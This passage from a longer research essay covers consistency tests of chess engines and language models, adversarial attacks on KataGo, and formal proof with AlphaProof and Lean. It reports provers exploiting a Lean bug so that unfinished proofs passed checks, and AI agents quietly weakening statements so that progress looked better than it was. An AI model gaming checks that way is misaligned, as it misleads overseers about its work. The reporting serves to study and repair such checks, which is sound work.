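Random sampling also understates how bad the worst cases are. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to look for positions that Leela rates differently after a half turn of the board. The algorithm started with 1,000 random positions, kept those with the largest differences, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes, and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Leela searched 1,600 nodes in this test. Among the positions the algorithm examined, 0.09% had a difference above 0.75, compared with 0.01% in a random sample.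 A second run found a difference above 1, which is more than half the scale.

Tests of Stockfish, a chess program with a different kind of search, help separate the effect of search from that of the evaluator. Stockfish could use either a neural network or an older formula written by human experts. Fluri and colleagues gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength, which took 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. The formula version was more consistent on most checks, despite its cruder evaluator. Its rating changed by more than 0.25 after a recommended move in 1.6% of positions, compared with 5.1% for the network version. This advantage disappeared when they cut the formula version back to 81,000 nodes. They call this slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluator does. The comparison at matched strength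 also shows that equally strong programs can differ a good deal in consistency.

A later study of Stockfish is more favorable to search. Earlier work had found many inconsistencies when Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves ahead, partly in randomly generated positions. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced those results and then tested 21,000 positions from real online games at a depth of 20 half-moves. For one type of reflection, differences in evaluation above 0.3 pawns almost vanished. They also ran Stockfish on 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case found a depth beyond which the disagreement didn't return.

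On the original collection of positions, however, increasing the search depth from 10 to 15 or 20 half-moves made the mirroring failures somewhat more common. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but gave the same player an advantage of 2.17 pawns in the mirrored position. The two evaluations stabilized only after depth 25. Martin and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, so an unfinished search examines different lines. They regard this as a normal property of the algorithm, not a bug. This matters for coherence because a finite search can introduce some dependence on how the board is described, as well as remove it.

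The same mixture appears in Go on the small 9×9 board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announces a collection of opening analyses about 70% larger than the previous version. It reports that the great majority of lines rated as draws stayed the same, but some other evaluations changed a lot.

### Language models without a search around them

Similar checks work on evaluators outside games. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, to forecast future events, and tested its answers against four rules:

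- The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1.
- Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer.
- Some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall over time, for example.
- Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, *P(A | B) · P(B) = P(B | A) · P(A)*.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For an event and its opposite, that means the two probabilities add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. GPT-4 committed strong violations in 10.9% of the tests with opposites, 12.5% of those with rewordings, 16.0% of those with one-directional quantities and 58.8% of those with Bayes' rule. The last figure isn't comparable with the others, because the Bayes' rule score is a square root, so a violation counts as strong if the two sides of the equation differ by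 more than 0.04. When the researchers asked the identical question several times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Fluri and colleagues then tried to fix one of these faults by telling GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. This cut the rate of strong violations for opposites to 2.9%, but the rate rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewordings and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. The samples are small, with only 51 sets of questions for Bayes' rule, so the increases may be noise. Even so, the results provide no evidence that enforcing one rule makes the forecasts more coherent in general.

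*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) applied checks like those on Leela to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model rated 500 pairs of equivalent chess positions for each type of change. According to the revised results of November 2026, every model failed on boards rotated by a half turn. At most 10.6% of the rotated pairs got ratings within three pawns of each other, about the value of a knight. The models often refused to rate the rotated position because it was supposedly illegal. In 818 answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true.

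Some of this may be due to the test positions. The researchers made them by playing random moves and removing the pawns, and in 223 of the 500 pairs the rotation also removed a right to castle. But the models refused to rate original positions 355 times and rotated ones 1,367 times, so the rotation itself made a difference. After three milder changes (swapping the colors, reflecting the board from left to right, and describing the position in words), the ratings still differed by more than three pawns in 13.0% to 40.9% of the pairs with two ordinary ratings.

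Five of the six models answered without first reasoning at length, so Hu and colleagues mostly tested evaluation without search. We can't tell from their results how much search would help, because the models also differ from Leela in training and in how they receive the position. The sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason before answering and was one of the two least consistent on the milder changes. A fair test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.

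When a check finds that two chess ratings contradict each other, people can play on from the position or search it more deeply to find out which rating was wrong, but they can't do the same for contradictory forecasts about the US Senate in 2035 until that year comes. Checking forecasts against the rules of probability can show that two of them can't both be right, but it can't detect errors in a set of forecasts that is consistent.

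### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go programs can also make mistakes that are consistent over most of a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero did, but it played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself, starting with weak versions and then moving to stronger ones. It could also use KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

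Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The trick worked only against versions with little or no search, and the researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and that attacker found the cyclic attack.

The attack exploits the way players capture stones in Go. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The attack goes roughly as follows:

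1. The attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones join up into a large ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and begins to fill its liberties.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it's too late to save the ring, and the attacker captures all of it.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

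KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to an attacker that used only 600 visits per move. It lost 82% of games with a million visits and 72% with 10 million. These last two figures are uncertain because each comes from only 50 games, but the loss rate clearly remained high after search had grown about 2,400-fold. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on expensive consumer hardware.

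The attacker is a weak Go player in general, and amateurs beat it easily. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. These results form a cycle among players, but they don't show a cycle in any one player's preferences. KataGo still chooses its moves by comparing search results on a single scale, and there is no reason to think it stops pursuing a win when it meets the attacker. The composite remains coherent in both senses, yet it loses nearly every game because it's wrong about which moves win.

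### Why search finds the danger so late

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly passes information between neighboring points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the connected stones. That works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel around, so the network counts the same liberties more than once and overestimates the group's safety. Wu found that a small change that breaks the ring removes the misjudgment, even if the rest of the tactical situation stays the same.

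Wu also estimated that large, endangered rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. A more complicated way of counting would therefore have done little to improve the network's results in training.

The evidence supports this second part of the explanation better than the first. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can pass information directly between distant points on the board. The program reached the level of top human players, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games, even though the program used 65,536 visits per move. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that choose moves exactly as it does.

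The network's estimates are wrong because of its blind spot, and search fails to correct them because it doesn't look far enough ahead. It would have to reach the capture of the ring or an earlier position in which the network detects the danger. The network detects it only at the last moment, so the search has to follow a long line of play through positions that the network rates as nearly certain wins. Visits that stop short of the capture only add more wrong estimates to the average, as in the earlier example of a loss too deep to reach.

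Gwern gave a similar account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about later attacks on KataGo. Gwern suggested that the attacks may delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to detect, and that the search then visits the critical line too few times to find it. Wang and colleagues publish their games on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, including five games with positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

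### Defended versions

Go should be an easy domain for fixing this vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues point out that the programs are already far better than humans, that an opponent can only make legal moves, and that even a novice can learn to avoid the cyclic attack. They tested several defenses by training new attackers against each.

Wu introduced the first defense in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with rings already on the board. This share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu then added positions from the new attack to the training games. The researchers retrained the attacker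 again, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

Researchers also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It plays as if it could then recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, and a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, although it worked less well against longer searches. KataGo had all the information it needed to avoid the mistake, since its search applies the repetition rule exactly and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

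For another defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096 visits.

That drop applies only to that attacker. After further training, the attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A low win rate for one attacker therefore doesn't show that a program is safe at that amount of search.

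| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
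| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Every attacker tested at several search levels won less often as the defending program searched more. Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a valid way to make a program more robust but won't make it fully robust on its own. The defenses also had some effect, because successful attacks took more computation to find. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. The obstacle is the computation required, since finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

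### Rare errors and chosen positions

The best defense of board-game search is that these failures hardly ever matter in ordinary play. According to Wu, a notable case of a large ring in danger comes up only once every few years in top professional games. Many Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before. Leela's serious contradictions are similarly rare. In a normal game, we should expect these programs to play excellent moves in pursuit of a win.

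Game results correct the network most reliably in the kinds of positions that come up often during training, so the remaining errors are rare. The reply that errors are rare therefore depends on who or what selects the positions. Both the genetic algorithm and the KataGo attackers searched for positions that the program misjudges, and they found far more errors than random sampling or years of normal play had. The board-game argument can ignore rare errors only if nothing in an agent's environment is searching for them.

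The external test made it possible to find these errors. When the attacker captures the ring and wins, the result under the rules shows that KataGo's 99% estimate was wrong. The researchers could train attackers on the number of games won, and Wu could train KataGo on the real outcomes of games with rings. Comparing KataGo's successive estimates with one another would have revealed very little, because for most of a typical game they showed KataGo winning.

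## AlphaProof and Lean: an exact checker and its limits

Formal mathematics is one of the few fields outside games with an equally exact external test. A computer can check whether each step of a proof follows if the whole proof is written in a suitable formal language. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, combines such a checker with a search modeled on AlphaZero's. It shows how much of the board-game argument still holds for a task that is not a game but has an exact definition of success.

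### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A user states a theorem and then applies tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. After every tactic, Lean shows the proof state, which lists the available facts and the open goals. When no goals remain, the tactics have built a proof term, which records the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion.

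A part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof term. The kernel accepts the term only if every step obeys Lean's logical rules, whether a mathematician, a language model or a faulty tactic produced it.

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a short example. Suppose we know that *n ≤ m* and want to prove that *n + k ≤ m + k* for every natural number *k*. A tactic for induction replaces this goal with two others:

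1. *n + 0 ≤ m + 0*
2. If *n + k ≤ m + k*, then *n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1*

The first goal is the fact we started with, so one tactic closes it. For the second, a tactic applies a theorem from Lean's library that removes the "+ 1" from both sides. The remaining goal is the assumption *n + k ≤ m + k*, so one more tactic finishes the proof.

People who haven't finished a proof can write "sorry" in place of the missing part. Lean then treats that part as if it were proved, and normally gives a warning.

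### Proving as a one-player game

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof turns this process into something like a game:

| Board game | Formal proof |
|---|---|
| Position | Proof state |
| Move | Tactic |
| Win | A complete proof that the kernel accepts |
| Estimated result of the game | Estimated number of tactics still needed |

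AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics for a given proof state and estimate how far the proof is from complete. That estimate is its evaluator. A tree search with nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero's uses both outputs and runs each tactic in Lean to determine its actual effect. Lean therefore provides both an exact simulator and an exact test of success.

The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the search can't list them all as it can list the legal moves in chess. Instead, the network proposes a few, and the search gets more from it in proof states that it visits often. Lample and colleagues also point out that a slightly inferior chess move often leaves the game open, whereas a bad tactic frequently leaves an unprovable goal. The search can waste much of its effort on such goals.

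Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof has no opponent and can undo any step. AlphaZero has to choose a move, wait for the reply and search again, while AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and commits to tactics only once it has a finished proof.

### Why the hardest part counts

When a tactic splits a goal into several, as in the induction example, the prover has to prove all of them. Lample and colleagues compare this to the alternation of moves in a game. The prover needs only one tactic that works, as a player needs only one good move, but it has to prove every resulting goal, as a winning move has to work against every reply.

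AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for each tactic, which favors short proofs. The value of a proof state is minus the number of tactics still needed, and if the state splits, its value is the lowest value among its parts:

*V(split) = min V(part)*, over all parts

Suppose one part needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 10. Their values are −3 and −10, so the value of the split is the minimum, −10. A split into parts that need 6 and 7 tactics has a better value, −7, although each proof takes 13 tactics in total. Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum over the sum partly because it encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

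The search also works on the part that looks hardest first. To compare options, it converts each value into a score between 0 and 1:

*Q = γ^(−V − 1)*

Here *γ* is a number slightly below 1. If it were 0.9, a goal one tactic from completion would score 1 and a goal ten tactics away would score about 0.39. When choosing among tactics, the search favors a high *Q*. When choosing which part of a split goal to work on, it uses *1 − Q*, so it favors the part with the low score. If that part turns out to be impossible, the search will not yet have put much effort into the easy parts.

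HyperTree Proof Search, the method of Lample and colleagues, handles splits differently. Its evaluator estimates the probability that the search can prove each part, and the method multiplies these probabilities. Two parts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.27. For simplicity, Lample and colleagues assume that success on one part is independent of success on the others. The product is never larger than its smallest factor, so here too the hardest part limits the value of the whole. But the product also falls when there are many parts. Ten parts with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.35.

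### Learning from 80 million statements

AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to practice on, because mathematics has no equivalent of the empty board from which every training game of Go can start. Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, including many different translations of the same problem.

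Many of these translations were wrong. On 50 test problems typical of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, the translator was right 60% of the time. The errors did little harm in training, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement worth trying to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result in the same way.

The network first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. It then trained on the 80 million statements, with each attempt randomly assigned to prove or disprove one. Successful attempts became training data for both outputs of the network. As with AlphaZero, the network improved the search, which then produced better training data.

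Training made search much more effective. The final network solved about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with 300 search steps each, a level that earlier versions didn't reach even with vastly more search. Increasing the average search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips, raised the success rate on these problems from 33.2% to 43.7%.

For problems that remain unsolved, AlphaProof can continue learning at test time. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains on these variants together with the original. This raised the success rate to 58.3% and used an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

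### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 IMO, which human experts translated into Lean. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the numbers with some property. For these, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest.

AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the combined score was 28 out of 42 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half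 hours, whereas AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days. Later systems have reached gold-medal level, but the 2024 result is still the clearest example of AlphaZero's method applied to proof.

### What a wrong evaluator can do

The main benefit of an exact checker is that a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to reject it. This mattered at the olympiad, where most of Gemini's candidate answers were wrong.

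The same is true of errors in the evaluator. Suppose the network estimates that a goal needs three more tactics when the goal is false. The search may keep returning to it, as it did to the losing move in the earlier chess example, and may use up its whole budget. But a false goal has no valid proof, so the only consequence for AlphaProof is an unsolved problem. A Go program with a similar error still has to make a move, and it plays the losing one, as KataGo did against the cyclic attack.

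To work on one part of a split goal, AlphaProof temporarily marks the other parts as proved, using a private axiom. This shortcut would be invalid in a finished proof, but it can't get into the results because the standard version of Lean separately checks every finished proof. That check also confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

Lean can check a finished proof exactly, but a failed search reveals little about whether a proof exists. HyperTree Proof Search gives a goal the value 0 when Lean has rejected every tactic the network suggested, even though another tactic might have worked. AlphaProof discards failed attempts instead of training on them. A Go program learns from its losses as well as its wins, because every finished game has a winner. A prover that overrates a certain kind of dead end gets no comparable correction unless it happens to find a disproof.

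Formal proof is similar to Go with respect to coherence. AlphaProof's objective is to find an accepted proof of a given statement, preferably a short one. Its developers fixed that objective in advance, and we can describe it without mentioning the evaluator. AlphaProof is therefore coherent in the stronger sense, and the conclusion of the board-game argument also applies to it. But it tries to prove the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one people intended.

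### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't match the meaning of the informal problem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, trace the steps from a textbook problem to a prover's score. Someone has to write the problem down correctly, translate it into Lean, run the prover, check the proof and count the results. The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so an error at any other stage can go undetected.

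Many errors come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers include 0, and subtraction among them stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. Division by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets these conventions can turn a hard problem into a trivial or false one.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x + 3*. It required the coefficient of every power of *x* to be odd, but in any polynomial the powers above its degree have a coefficient of 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none. The corrected version considers only powers up to the polynomial's degree.

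Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in the collection. In 252 of them, the source was clear and the translation was wrong. In 23 cases the source relied on a convention that experts take for granted, and in 16 the source itself contained a mistake. For instance, the published version of one problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős lacked a condition and was trivial as written.

Provers are good at finding such errors. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof and other systems on the collection, and mainly find misformalizations when they inspect the results. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a newer prover on 236 statements listed as open. It solved eight real problems, but it also found short disproofs of several flawed statements. One was meant to be the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier, but the Lean version lacked a hypothesis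 and was therefore false.

The prover's successes tend to include flawed statements, even though it isn't designed to find them, because a statement that is trivial or false by accident is usually much easier to settle than a real open problem. Suppose 5 of 100 open problems have flawed translations, and a prover settles all five along with two of the others. Five of its seven apparent breakthroughs would then rest on flawed statements, although only 5% of all the statements are flawed. The search for proofs finds rare errors in much the same way as the attacks on KataGo did.

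People can also disagree about what a proof has achieved. In 2025 a system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős's Problem 124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say Aristotle exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but the proof didn't use it. The kernel can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how the formal statement relates to Erdős's question.

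Some questions allow a correct but useless answer. If a problem asks for the smallest number with a certain property, a prover might answer "the smallest number with that property" and prove this correct. *Formal Conjectures* therefore leaves the decision about whether an answer is meaningful to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can judge this.

### What audits of the benchmarks found

Misformalizations also distort the benchmarks that researchers use to compare provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs that look for common mistakes to audit five widely used Lean benchmarks, some in competing versions. Across 13 versions with 10,318 problems, the programs found 4,833 possible defects. Of these, 398 came with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to a supposed theorem.

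These figures aren't error rates, because many problems appear in several versions, one problem can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. More than half of the certified defects (208) came from one benchmark, ProverBench, largely because its files declared axioms. If a file declares the statement to be proved as an axiom, a prover can cite the axiom instead of proving the statement.

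Mistakes in problem statements can lower or raise provers' scores. The researchers corrected 20 problems that were unprovable as written, and one prover then solved three of them and another solved two. Other mistakes make problems too easy, for example by leaving out half of what a question asked. The provers they tested had lower success rates on a corrected version of a benchmark with many such mistakes.

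An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. This suggests that unfaithful statements can have a small overall effect on a benchmark score, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether one particular theorem is stated correctly.

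### Invalid proofs that pass a check

A checking program can also accept an incomplete proof. Many programs that evaluate provers run a proof through Lean and then look for the word "sorry". Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug in the "apply?" tactic, which normally searches the library for a useful theorem. Under certain conditions, the tactic left a goal unproved without the usual warning, so the proof seemed finished and didn't contain the word "sorry".

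Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happened. They tested three provers with plain sampling and with tree search, allowing both methods the same number of attempts per problem. In plain sampling, the prover wrote many complete proofs, each independently of the others. In tree search, a language model proposed intermediate steps, and the search spent more attempts on steps that had led to accepted proofs or that the model had rated highly in a separate call.

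The researchers then asked Lean to list the axioms behind every accepted proof. An unfinished proof depends on a special axiom called "sorryAx", even if the bug hides the warning. For the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the results on 659 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates were as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Method | Problems solved before the audit | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
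| 32 | Plain sampling | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 32 | Tree search | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| 128 | Plain sampling | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| 128 | Tree search | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Vamshi and Yang explicitly decline to attribute the number of invalid proofs to search. Plain sampling with the same prover also produced invalid proofs, and the audit found none from the other two provers with either method. The affected prover's developers had already reported that it sometimes exploited this bug. Tree search also found more valid proofs. With 128 attempts, the audit removed almost the same share of solutions for both methods, 44% for plain sampling and 43% for tree search. With 32 attempts, it removed 31% and 41%, but these shares are based on only 13 and 27 solutions from a single run.

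Search could still plausibly make the problem worse. It treated every proof that passed the initial check as a success, so it could direct further attempts toward steps that led to invalid proofs. Vamshi and Yang accept that search could increase the number of invalid proofs from a model that already produces them. The experiment can't establish this, but it does show that a search can't be more reliable than the test used to reward it.

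Unlike many problems with learned evaluators, this one has known repairs:

- Use a patched version of Lean. The bug in "apply?" no longer exists in current versions.
- List the axioms behind every proof, and reject anything beyond the three standard ones. This also excludes a method called "native_decide", which trusts Lean's whole compiler instead of only the kernel.
- Compare the finished proof with the original statement. Tools such as SafeVerify and Comparator do this, because a prover might otherwise change a definition and prove something easier.

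Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend making the strict checks part of the training reward as well, so that provers don't learn to exploit the weaker ones. Even the kernel is software and could have bugs. *Formal Conjectures* mentions one exploit that has since been fixed. But once someone finds such an error, they can usually correct it for every future proof.

### Statements that change along the way

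The risk of misformalization grows when AI systems write the intermediate statements as well as the proofs. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, used AI agents to translate a proof of about 100 pages into Lean. The theorem concerns a test of whether two parties who share quantum entanglement answer questions consistently, and is essential to a famous result in complexity theory. The agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days.

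During the project, the agents sometimes made a difficult step easier by changing what it claimed, which Lu and colleagues call statement drift. One step was supposed to construct an object with certain properties, but in an early version the agents assumed that such an object existed. In another case, the agents had to prove that two expressions were equal, and they defined one as the other. Lean accepted both versions because each proof was valid for the statement the agents had written.

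This made progress look better than it was. At the end of April 2026, only one explicit "sorry" remained in the project, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 statements the researchers were tracking weren't fully formalized. When the agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of explicit gaps rose to ten before falling to zero.

Lu and colleagues used other agents to compare every proposed change with the original paper, and added automatic checks for recurring tricks, such as assumptions that repeat the conclusion. Human experts made the final decision when the paper and the Lean version disagreed. Sometimes the paper was wrong, and the team corrected two conditions in the published theorem. One of the original paper's authors audited the final statement. Lean had checked every line of the proof, but it couldn't make the judgments these reviews required.

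### Statements checked before anyone has a proof

For a single important theorem, people can greatly reduce this risk by agreeing on the formal statement beforehand. In *Formal Conjectures*, reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check each new statement. Contributors also test new definitions by proving simple facts about them, and the collection contains 2,144 such tests. Testing the definition of "all coefficients odd" on *x + 3*, for example, would have exposed the mistake.

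Fixing a statement in advance also prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit a proof they have already found. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an outside force. The accompanying Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes, such as to notation. It established two of the four alternatives in the official description of the Millennium Prize problem. Formal proofs of statements from the collection also confirmed two other major results of 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

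Readers of these proofs don't have to check every step. They can focus on whether a comparatively short statement has the right meaning. Other people examined that statement before the proof existed, but it may still contain mistakes, so the maintainers inspect it again whenever someone proves an open conjecture.

### Newer provers and the role of search

AlphaProof's successors use the same test but less of AlphaZero's search. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes one of them, AlphaProof Nexus. Its agents outline a proof, edit the incomplete parts and use AlphaProof to prove individual goals. Other agents rate the outlines, and the system continues with the most promising ones. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. The agents that rate the outlines are learned evaluators and can be wrong, but a problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts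 the proof.

The system h1, which found the flaw in the Poincaré conjecture, is even simpler. A language model edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again until the proof passes an independent check or the budget runs out. It periodically summarizes what it has learned and continues from there. The program doesn't require the model to build a tree or compare alternatives. Moalla and colleagues found that h1 solved more of five open Erdős problems than AlphaProof Nexus did for the same cost and with the same language model.

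On 100 solved problems and supporting statements from *Formal Conjectures*, AlphaProof without its test-time learning proved 43.1% with 1,000 search steps and 48.7% with 16,000. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, proved 26.5% when it had to write the whole proof without using Lean, and 62% when it could test its work in Lean and revise it. The comparison isn't exact, because the revisions also gave the model more computation, but it suggests that feedback from an exact checker can improve results more than making a tree search 16 times larger.

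This weakens the board-game argument's claim that search makes the composite coherent. A prover can reliably pursue a fixed objective without a tree search around an evaluator, as long as it keeps working until its proof passes the external test. A language model that revises its reasoning without such a test must rely on its own judgment, or another model's, to decide when the work is correct.

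## Mathematical reasoning with learned verifiers: when more search makes answers worse

Most AI systems that solve mathematics problems write their reasoning in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. A system that searches for such a solution usually compares candidates with a learned verifier, an evaluator trained to predict whether a solution or a step is correct. Test problems still have right answers, so researchers can check afterward against an answer key how often the search succeeded.

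Mathematical reasoning with learned verifiers is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with AlphaProof. Both involve mathematical problems with right answers, but here the system uses only a learned verifier during the search. The comparison is imperfect because these studies use smaller models and mostly easier problems, and written reasoning is much less constrained than a proof in Lean.

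### Verifiers and beam search

Researchers mainly use two kinds of learned verifier:

- An outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Developers train it on complete solutions, which they label by comparing the final answers with the key.
- A process verifier, usually called a process reward model, estimates whether each step is correct. Developers train it on solutions with a label for every step.

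Process and outcome verifiers can disagree about the same step. If a model expands a bracket correctly but the expansion doesn't lead to a solution, a process verifier should score the step high and an outcome verifier should score it low.

The simplest way to search with a verifier is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N complete solutions independently, and the system submits the one with the highest score. Beam search uses the verifier earlier, while the solutions are still incomplete. With 64 candidates and a beam width of 8, it works as follows:

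1. The model writes 64 possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best 8.
3. The model continues each of these in 8 different ways, which gives 64 new candidates.
4. The system repeats the last two stages until it has 8 complete solutions.

A single wrong score does more damage in beam search than in AlphaZero's search, because beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped, while AlphaZero's search can go back to a move that looked bad at first. A finished solution also only gets another score from the verifier, whereas the rules of Go determine the result of a finished game.

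### An early lead that disappears

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured how this kind of search performs as it grows. They tested two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes several independent solutions without a verifier. Their measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

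With only one finished solution, beam search did much better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K with a process verifier, it led by more than 20 percentage points, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook beam search with an outcome verifier at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Part of beam search's early lead came from extra computation, since it wrote eight candidates for every step of its one solution.

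The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points of coverage. Level 5 problems are the hardest. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the researchers left all problems of that level out of the training data.

| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
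| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
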